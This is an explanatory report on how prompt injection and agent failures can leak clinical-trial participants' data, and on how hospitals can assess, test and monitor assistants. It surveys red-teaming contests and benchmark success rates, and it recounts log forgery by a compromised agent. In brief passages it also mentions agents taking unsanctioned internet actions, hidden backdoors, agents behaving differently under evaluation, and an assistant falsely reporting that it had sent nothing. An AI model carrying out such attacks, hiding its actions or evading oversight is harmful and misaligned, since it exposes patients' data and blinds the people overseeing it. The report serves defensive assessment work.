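All the cases from EchoLeak to September's ChatGPT flaw were demonstrations of prompt injection. The thefts used stolen credentials, faulty server software or undisclosed methods. Perhaps criminals prefer methods they already know. A break-in at a provider also gives them many customers' prompts at once, while a planted email works only if its recipient asks the assistant a relevant question.

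### Criminal use and the missing reports

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with prompt injection. This is evidence of interest, but it does not establish that anyone has stolen records this way.

IBM found in 2025 that 13% of organisations had reported breaches related to AI, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*. A breach "related to AI" could be anything from a stolen password to a planted instruction. The second figure means little without knowing how many organisations without a breach lacked the same controls.

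The attackers whom Dragos observed wanted access to computing. They used the AWS keys to look for further credentials and tried to switch on AI models in the accounts. The bait consisted of credentials and links, so their behaviour provides almost no evidence about demand for medical or genetic data.

None of these public cases involved the theft of research participants' data through prompt injection. The closest is Check Point's demonstration with laboratory results, in which data went only to the researchers' own server.

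That is weak reassurance, because such a theft would be hard to notice. Rovo's user saw ordinary suggestions about tickets, ChatGPT's output stated that it had sent nothing, and three companies whose business is running servers did not know they had intruders. A hospital's log would show a valid query from a coordinator's account. Even if the hospital suspected a theft, it might not be able to determine whose entries had been taken, which it would need to know before telling the participants.

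Companies that discover a leak don't always publish it. OpenRouter says some affected providers have posted nothing, although OpenRouter itself has notified the users concerned. Researchers have mostly tested popular office products and chatbots, while connectors to trial databases are new. Claude's connection to Medidata dates only from January 2026, which has left little time for anyone to attack it, or to detect and report an attack.

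## How often do attacks succeed in tests, and what do the figures mean?

In published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0% to 78.6%. The tests differed in the model's task, its safeguards and the number of tries. Incident reports can't provide a success rate because nobody counts the attacks that failed. Testers can count them, and they usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of tested scenarios, in which the attacker met the goal. These two measures can differ widely for the same test.

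### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their operators' rules. The company Gray Swan AI ran the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories sponsored it. The contest was a form of red teaming, in which people or programs are authorised to try to make a system fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

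One simulated agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions were to look up only the patient it was talking to and never reveal anyone else's records. Participants played the patient and tried to persuade the agent to disclose another person's record, and some succeeded. The agent's lookup tool could open any of the 100 records, so only the model's compliance with its instructions protected the other 99 patients.

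About 3.4% of attack attempts in the competition succeeded. The paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Quoting 12.7% as the chance that a single attack works overstates that chance almost fourfold.

Attacks breached confidentiality in 17.1% of sessions. Participants who typed their attack to the agent succeeded in 7.8% of sessions, and those who planted it in material the agent would read succeeded in 29.8%. The higher rate for planted attacks is a concern for research assistants, which are used largely to read other people's material. Some of the gap may come from differences between scenarios, since participants didn't use both methods equally in all of them.

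Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 attacks that had worked and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. After a single query, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten queries, most models had done so in nearly all scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer. The percentages are high partly because the researchers had discarded the attacks that failed. They show how often an attacker can succeed by reusing methods that worked elsewhere, as many real attackers would do first.

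### Attacks that the user cannot see

Gray Swan asked participants in its next large contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, to hide the attack as well as carry it out, because a user who notices something odd can close the session and call the IT department. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in scenarios covering office tools, programming and the use of a computer screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

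In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task and about to read a passage written by the participant. In one, a user had asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the passage was meant to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's reply for signs of the attack. Most scenarios required the participant to pass both checks, but seven used only the action check and two used only the reply check.

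At least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, but on Opus 4.5 in only 13. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used office tools and similar software (4.8% of attempts) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

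For research records, these rates are too low in one respect, because they count only the successes that the model's reply doesn't reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the planted action in about 16% of attempts, but the reported 8.5% includes only the cases, about half of those, in which its reply gave no sign of the attack. If the action is sending a patient's entry to a stranger, the data has been exposed whether or not the user notices. Hidden successes are worse because nobody will investigate them, but a hospital should count both kinds.

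Published accounts of the Arena also give different figures for the number of attempts. The paper's introduction gives more than 240,000, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives "more than 250,000" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The paper's description of its data collection gives 271,588, which Dziemian (2026) rounds to 272,000 in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The first two figures are minimums, so they are consistent with the exact count. The exact count is better to use because it excludes duplicate attacks and the published success rates are based on it.

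A larger discrepancy could come from whether the success rate counts attempts or submissions. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts.

Unlike a stranger emailing a hospital, the participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But each attacker controlled only one passage and could not add another as the agent worked. The researchers had also switched off extended reasoning in most models, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

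In the contest, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against the openly available model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One participant produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A laboratory that uses a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks designed for other models.

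### The laboratories' own figures

Gray Swan has turned successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark, a standard set of tests that laboratories can run on each new model. The laboratories publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 surpassed that result in July.

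*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's card on how often attackers succeeded. They succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single tries and 2.0% of the time within 15 tries. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, were 3.1% and 20.0%, so an attacker was more likely to succeed with one try against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. The lowest rate within 15 tries for any other developer's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark.

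OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. It reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 tries against GPT-6 Astra, on 1,810 attacks from the contests of early 2026. It also gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card. The set of attacks, the version of the model or its settings could explain the difference. Anthropic's 2.0% and OpenAI's 8.5% therefore don't show that one model is four times as safe as the other. Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, and both companies cut their rate by roughly two-thirds from one model to the next.

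OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the external benchmark is better evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) suggests that, as in the 2025 contest, direct attacks on Sol rarely worked and attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.

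The same model can look safe in one test and unsafe in another. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal evaluation. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to take actions such as disclosing private information. Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. The 52% figure doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, and the figure from the internal evaluation doesn't estimate this either.

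These results also become outdated quickly. In a later card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that model's successor on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The Arena paper covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed against 45% of a selected set of successful attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro, which failed against 16%. Gemini 4 is newer than both. A hospital can't assume that a new version is at least as safe as the one it tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI observed regressions in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

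### What repeated tries do to the rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are also independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

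For Opus 5, *p* is 0.002 and *k* is 15, which gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%. The measured rate was also below the calculated rate for the other models for which Schneier's post gives both figures.

| Model | One try, measured | 15 tries, if independent | 15 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
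| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding can't explain this. Even if the true one-try rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the lowest value that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The most likely explanation is that successes cluster in particular scenarios. For example, a benchmark might have 100 scenarios, with 96 where no attack ever works and four where each try works 5% of the time. The average success rate for one try would be 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. Within 15 tries, an attacker would succeed about 54% of the time in each of the four weak scenarios and never in the rest, so the average over all 100 would be 2.1%, close to the measured figure. With more tries, the average would approach 4% but never exceed it.

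The numbers in this example are invented, but tests have found equally uneven weaknesses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an attacking model can change its approach over several turns. Against a small openly available model, gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded in more than 70% of its 50 tries in each of seven scenarios. It succeeded less than 20% of the time in nine others, and never in three of those, so an average over all 21 scenarios would describe few of them well.

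Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme case. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level after eight, so some ways of attacking the model evidently kept failing however often the attackers repeated them. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without any safeguards.

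So "2.0% within 15 tries" is an average, and a hospital may face almost no risk in most of its assistant's tasks and a serious risk in a few. The hospital can't tell from the average which tasks those are, and an attacker who finds one will keep using it.

### What a low rate means over many documents

The 0.2% success rate applies only to documents that contain an attack, and most documents don't. Suppose the trial coordinator's assistant reads 10,000 emails, papers and web pages from outside the hospital in a year, and the 0.2% rate holds. If ten of them contain an attack, the hospital should expect about one successful attack every 50 years. If 500 do, it should expect one a year. Nobody has measured how many such documents a hospital receives, so any estimate of annual risk based on a benchmark depends on a guess about that number.

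An attacker who doesn't care which hospital is compromised has better odds. Sending a planted email to 1,000 hospitals costs little, and at a 0.2% success rate the attacker can expect two successes on average, whether or not the hospitals' results are independent. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%. If all 1,000 hospitals used the same model in the same way, a given email might fail at nearly all of them or work at many at once. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about scale, noting that agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

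The success rate also doesn't measure how much data an attack takes. One successful attack on the coordinator's assistant could take a single telephone number or all 5,000 participants' entries, and either would count as one success.

### Tests closer to research records

Most of the scenarios behind these figures involve shopping, code or office work, but a few tests are more relevant to hospitals and laboratories.

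The medical benchmark MPIB has 9,697 cases of prompt injection. It measures clinical harm more than leakage, so a good score is little evidence that an assistant keeps records private. Researchers have also used AgentDojo, an older benchmark of agents with simulated tools, to study whether planted text makes an agent leak personal data that it sees during a task. The coordinator's situation is similar, because the assistant has to open participants' entries to write the reminders, and an attacker only has to redirect data already in the context window.

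The privacy audit by Das and colleagues, in which an insurance verifier asks probing questions, is the closest match for a chatbot that trial participants can question. It counts both explicit and implicit leaks. Six of the 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries* also concern leaks of personal or other protected data, all of it synthetic.

OpenAI's September card includes a test with no outside attacker. Agents worked in simulated email, messaging, project-management and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though every task could be completed safely. With the default rules about when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate of data exfiltration was 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Without those rules, the rates were 14.1% and 4.3%, so the rules helped Sol considerably but not Astra. An agent can't ask for permission to disclose something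 if it doesn't recognise that it is about to disclose it. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so honest users would meet such failures less often.

None of these tests measures how often an assistant gives participants' records to an outsider when it is connected to a live trial database with a coordinator's real permissions. They also can't detect differencing, because a model could resist every planted instruction in the Gray Swan benchmark and still answer both questions about Eastmoor.

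### Is the problem nearly solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved. About seven months later, the technology news site The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline is based on one result from Anthropic's card for the model. No attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 worked as a browser agent.

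The result depended on Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's products that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions by the agent. Without it, the success rate against Opus 5 was 3.7%. Which model did better also depended on the test. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 here, at 0.93%, but worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the success rate within 15 tries was 5.9% against Sonnet 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

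A score of zero also doesn't rule out failures. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, and each was tried once, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But Anthropic tested a fixed list rather than a random sample, and an attacker can look for scenarios missing from that list.

The strongest objection to the optimistic view is that real attackers adapt. CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of 0%. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, which makes those tests useless as a warning.

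OpenAI's work on GPT-Red shows how much the success rate depends on the attacker. OpenAI reported that, on an internal copy of the Arena, human red-teamers had found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red found them in 84%. A hospital that had seen only the human result would have thought most of the scenarios safe. OpenAI can use such an attacker to train better models, as it did with Astra, but other people can build one too.

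There is also considerable evidence for optimism. Willison (2026) described an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, and agreed that the laboratories' training appears to have made these attacks much harder. However, 17.8% of single attempts against the same model succeeded when it used a graphical interface. The email result is reassuring about email, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in every other use of the model.

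Schneier takes a middle position. He holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader commented on the post that the paper Schneier linked as proof is about jailbreaks rather than injection, and that future kinds of model might not share the weakness. The objection is fair, and it is consistent with David C's argument, which concerns current language models. The design a hospital uses now can be a problem even if a better one is possible.

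The two sides disagree less about the measured success rates than about which uses are acceptable at those rates. A success rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts public papers, where the worst outcome is a bad summary. Willison advises against using an assistant in production where an injection could cause irreversible damage, no matter how many attempts have failed. Disclosing a participant's genome would cause that kind of damage.

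## How can an organisation assess an assistant before and after it is connected?

Before connecting an assistant to real records, an organisation can work out which records it could disclose, decide which failures would rule it out, and then test it on invented records. After connecting it, staff can watch for leaks and repeat the assessment when something important changes. Published success rates can't replace this work because they were measured with different tasks, safeguards and data.

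The table shows a reasonable division of the work, though job titles vary.

| Step | University | Hospital | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the data and connections | Lead scientist and research IT | Trial manager and IT security | Data owner and IT security |
| Map where prompts and outputs are stored | Research data office | Data protection officer | Privacy and purchasing teams |
| Rate likelihood and harm | Data protection officer and ethics committee | Data protection officer and clinical governance committee | Privacy and security teams |
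| Decide what would stop deployment | Senior research officer | Clinical governance committee | Executive responsible for the data |
| Test | Security team or outside testers | Security team or outside testers | Security team or outside testers |
| Monitor | Security team | Security team | Security team |
| Start a reassessment after a change | Lead scientist | Trial manager | Data owner |

The people who want the assistant know most about the task, so they should supply the facts, but somebody else should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose a similar split for hospitals, in which suppliers document where a model and its training data came from, IT security staff verify this, and clinical governance committees oversee the evaluation of the model's clinical performance.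 Their article is an opinion piece (a Viewpoint), and they don't test whether hospitals that work this way have fewer leaks.

In a post reprinted by New Business, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it before anyone connects it to real data. The NCSC doesn't specify which jobs should carry these responsibilities, but it says the people who hold them need the power and the incentive to intervene. An analyst who can see a leak but must wait for a committee before disconnecting anything lacks that power.

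### Should the assistant be connected at all?

The broadest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out any agent that opens trial participants' entries. But they also warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, which suggests they expect some agents to have some access. They leave each organisation to decide which tasks qualify by rating an agent's actions for impact, likelihood and reversibility.

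Goh and colleagues would allow more. In one of their examples, an assistant inside a hospital's record system drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, which a clinician must approve before the record changes. This approval can catch a wrong dose but does little for confidentiality, because the patient's details have already entered the context window by the time the clinician sees the draft.

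The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to ask how much autonomy a system needs and not to rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends extra measures for higher-risk deployments, so it evidently expects some organisations to go beyond the low-risk tasks of the joint advice. The August advice is interim while the NCSC writes formal guidance, and DIGIT reports that the NCSC expects effective practices to change as evidence develops.

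American guidance is less complete. In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked the public for advice on securing agents. Hansen, in the news outlet MeriTalk, reports that NIST wanted comments only on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST excluded comments on chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously, unless they bore directly on agents. The trial coordinator's assistant, which reads email and drafts reminders but changes nothing, would fall outside the request. Yet EchoLeak took data from an assistant that was only answering a question. A hospital would be wise to apply the advice on agents to any assistant that retrieves records on its own.

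Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Commenters also asked the government for guidance on applying them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the many respondents who want NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in avoiding a new set of rules, but a hospital that already follows NIST's catalogue of security controls would also find an extension easier to adopt.

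NIST plans to extend its general catalogue of controls with overlays for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an annotated outline for a different use, predictive AI. A hospital connecting an assistant this year therefore has to adapt the general catalogue on its own.

### From an inventory to a decision

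The inventory starts with the records the assistant can reach, then adds the routes by which data could leave. For the coordinator's assistant, the records are the 5,000 entries and the inbox, and the route out is web search. The NCSC advises also counting keys, access grants and signed-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it went wrong. An inventory of connectors alone would miss a second database that the assistant could open through a session the coordinator had left signed in.

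The next step is to follow one request through every system that handles it and list each copy of the data. A reminder to one participant might leave text in the chat history, the supplier's logs, a search company's logs and the assistant's saved notes. For each copy, the data protection officer needs to know who holds it, who can read it, how long it lasts and how to delete it. Goh and colleagues advise keeping each user's saved conversations separate and leaving patient data and passwords out of the operator's instructions. The list should also include the hospital's own monitoring log, which is another store of participants' data if it records prompts and retrieved text.

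The officer can then use the map to rate the risks. European and British data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Large-scale use of health or genetic data typically qualifies. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. Judging necessity is useful here because ordinary scheduling software might write the same reminders without a language model. In the United States, HIPAA requires hospitals to analyse risks to electronic health information. Neither assessment is designed for trade secrets or pathogen research, so a company has to rate those risks separately.

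Assessors can check for risks they have missed by using the lists of common software risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or functions than its job requires. The joint advice recommends OWASP's material for threat modelling, but cautions that this list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, may miss threats specific to agents. OWASP's separate 2026 list for agentic applications is meant to cover those threats. Neither list measures how likely or harmful a given failure would be in a hospital's own trial.

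It is better to score likelihood and harm separately and set a limit on harm that no low likelihood can offset, especially since nobody has good data on likelihood. Many organisations instead rate each from one to five and multiply the scores, which can mislead. The theft of all 5,000 entries might score one for likelihood and five for harm, while a reminder that mentions an unnecessary appointment detail might score five for likelihood and one for harm. Both products are five, even though the hospital could correct the reminder template the next day but could never recover the stolen entries.

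Before anyone sees a test result, the committee should decide which failures would stop deployment, because a team that has spent six months on a project will find reasons to excuse a failure. At a minimum, the NCSC expects staff to be able to understand, monitor and contain what an agent does. For the trial, the committee might refuse to connect the assistant if an invented participant's details left the hospital in any test, if the logs couldn't show whose entries it had read, or if nobody on duty could disconnect it. Under European and British law, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

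Goh and colleagues recommend escalating a model that fails their checks instead of just rejecting it. A model that passes the early stages but fails a late one may have been deliberately tampered with. This risk matters most to hospitals that download an openly available model to keep data in-house. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which hidden behaviours planted in a model survived the usual safety training, so a hospital can't assume that its own training would remove them.

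### Testing with invented patients

Testers should first connect the assistant to a copy of the system filled with synthetic records, which describe people who don't exist. The copy needs the same connectors, permissions and settings as the real system, since a permission error won't show up in a test that uses different permissions. The records also need to look plausible, because obviously fake patient names such as "Test Test" could reveal to the assistant that it is being tested. The joint advice notes that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

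Before testing starts, a written agreement should authorise it and name the systems, the dates, the testers and a person to call if something goes wrong. The supplier usually has to agree too, because the tests run partly on its servers.

Testers place decoys among the synthetic records. Each decoy contains a name or detail that appears nowhere else, so if that detail turns up where it shouldn't, they know that something has leaked. They use a different decoy in each location so they can trace where the leak came from. Dragos used the same principle when it planted secrets in prompts. In a hospital, the decoys might work as follows.

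| Where testers put the decoy | Where they look for it | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| A trial entry the task doesn't need | Drafts and web-search terms | The assistant uses or sends more than the task requires |
| A folder the user can't open | The user's answers | A permission has failed |
| One user's conversation | Another user's answers | Saved material has crossed between users |
| A prompt containing a monitored link | The link's access log | A person or program has opened the link, perhaps from a copy of the prompt |

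Searching an assistant's output only for an invented participant's exact name will miss leaks that describe the participant without naming them. The assistant might leave out the name but mention "the Eastmoor patient with Fabry disease", so testers should also look for the invented participant's distinctive details.

Decoys can stay in place after launch, but not in the trial database, where an invented participant could end up in the results. A shared folder or an inbox is safer. The security team should keep a private list of the decoys, so that a colleague who finds one doesn't mistake it for a real patient and try to book an appointment.

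General benchmarks don't replace these tests. Goh and colleagues describe MedSafetyBench, which scores models on how they handle unsafe medical requests, including requests for another patient's records. A model that refuses such requests may still have a connector that can fetch the records. The joint advice recommends building test scenarios from the organisation's threat model, then varying the tools, the model and the degree of autonomy. For the coordinator's assistant, that means testing it with planted emails, prying questions from staff and honest requests.

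### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose testers give the assistant 300 ordinary requests and find no leaks. If each request has the same probability *p* of causing a leak, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The testers want the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true rate were 1% or more, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no leaks. They can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* independent trials with no failures is about 3/*n*. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

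If coordinators make 10,000 requests a year and the upper limit on the leak rate is 1%, there could still be as many as 100 leaks a year. To lower the limit to one leak a year, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a leak.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running ten requests 30 times each produces 300 results, but if the outcome depends entirely on the request, the testers have made only ten observations, and the upper limit is about 26%. If one of 300 independent trials leaks, the limit rises to about 1.6%. After any leak, the team should fix the cause and test with new requests, because passing the old ones may only show that those cases are fixed.

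The rule fails against an attacker who adapts. Suppose one of 10,000 possible versions of a planted email always works and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 different versions at random has a 97% chance of missing the one that works. The calculated limit of 1% would be correct, since the true rate across all versions is 0.01%. But an attacker who learns from each failure and finds the working version will then use it every time, with a 100% success rate.

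A report on tests against attackers should therefore state who attacked, what they knew, how long they had and how many attempts they made at each task. NIST's CAISI reached similar conclusions from experiments with planted instructions, and recommends examining results task by task and repeating attacks. Even a thorough report covers only the attackers who took part, and a stronger attacker may succeed where they failed, as GPT-Red did.

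In their joint advice, the agencies recommend testing but acknowledge that current methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also advise starting with limited access and expanding it only as evaluations support it, but they don't specify what result would justify an expansion. The rule of three is still useful for accidental leaks during honest work, where nobody is searching for the worst case.

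### A log that recorded forgeries as genuine

After launch, the security team depends heavily on logs. Under the joint advice, operators should record prompts, tool calls, memory use and actions, flag unusual patterns, and deny agents write access to the logs. In November, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) showed in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* that a log can look complete and still be wrong.

They tested Connexin, an open system they had built for clinical research, after it had passed its own checks. In Connexin, several agents pass work to one another. One might define which patients to study, for example, and another might check the result. Each agent runs in its own container, and every message between agents passes through a relay, a program that checks whether the sender may use that route and writes an entry in the audit log.

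The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken full control of one agent, the worker. They ran 11 kinds of attack against the original system, 100 times each. Each agent sat on its own network, so the worker could not contact other components directly, and the relay rejected every message that broke the routing rules. These defences blocked all 500 attempts at five kinds of attack. All 600 attempts at the other six kinds succeeded, allowing the worker to impersonate the reviewing agent, read and use up messages meant for another component, replay old messages, read the audit log and reach the internet.

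The relay accepted any sender's name given in a message, so it logged all 100 impersonations as genuine messages from the reviewer. The log did not record when the worker read another component's messages. An investigator relying on that log would have blamed the reviewer and might have replaced its model, while the compromised worker kept running.

Alzahrani and Alaskar's remedy took about 80 lines of code in the relay, plus a change to the network settings:

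- Each agent gets its own secret credential, and the relay checks it against the sender's name.
- The relay rejects repeated messages and any with a timestamp outside a 30-second window.
- Only the owner of a mailbox can read its messages or mark them as handled.
- Only the operator can read the audit log.
- The agents have no route to the internet.

The new version blocked all 1,200 attempts, including 100 of a twelfth kind that used no credential. It also logged each refused request under the agent that had actually made it. For small messages, the changes added about 0.23 milliseconds to each handover. With 16 senders at once, the relay handled 8% fewer messages.

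The attacks were scripts, no language model took part, and the system had only two agents. Running the same script 100 times against the same code adds little to running it once, so the 1,200 blocked attempts are strong evidence about the 12 attacks tested but weak evidence about any others. The researchers were also testing a remedy they had designed themselves. The failure in the original system is still clear, because one forged entry is enough to prove that the log can be wrong.

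Alzahrani and Alaskar's findings suggest several questions for committees. A committee should ask where each agent's identity comes from, whether the log records refused actions, who can read the log, whether one agent can interfere with another's messages and whether agents can reach outside systems. It should also ask whether anyone has tested the system with a compromised agent. A supplier that has run only functional checks knows no more about how its system would behave in that case than Alzahrani and Alaskar knew about theirs before their study.

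A single assistant can cause similar confusion when its queries appear in the database log under the coordinator's name. The NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft NIST project on the subject. The project concerns how organisations should identify and control agents that can reach their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. For the trial, the log should record the coordinator, the assistant and the request that led to each query.

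### Responding to a suspected leak

Monitoring outgoing traffic can reveal that an agent is misbehaving, and a hospital can do it without understanding what the model is doing. On 28 July 2026, the security team at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But if a planted email got an assistant to send out one participant's diagnosis, far less data would move, and a decoy might be the only way to detect it.

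The organisation should first stop the assistant. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the model. The security team should also revoke the connector's credentials, which may still work after the chat window is closed. It should then preserve the logs, including the supplier's, before routine deletion removes them. A short retention period reduces how much a thief can copy, but it also leaves less evidence of whose entries the thief took.

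Under NIH's Data Use Certification, approved users of controlled-access data must notify NIH within 24 hours of identifying unauthorised sharing, a security breach or an accidental release that could compromise confidentiality. This applies even when there is no attacker, so a scientist who realises on Tuesday morning that they pasted controlled genomic data into a public chatbot last week should report it by Wednesday morning. Under European and British law, organisations generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

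Few hospitals could identify every participant affected by a leak within a day, so the first report will usually be incomplete. Staff should know in advance who sends it and which agreement covers each dataset. Rehearsing with a synthetic leak is a good way to check whether the supplier's emergency contact can be reached at the weekend.

### Reassessing after a change

The NCSC advises organisations to review regularly whether an agent's autonomy still matches the risk they are willing to accept. A yearly review would be too slow on its own, since suppliers can replace a model several times a year. The organisation should also review the assistant whenever there is a new model, connector, permission, memory feature, retention policy or group of users. The contract should require the supplier to announce any of these changes it makes, because the hospital may not notice them otherwise.

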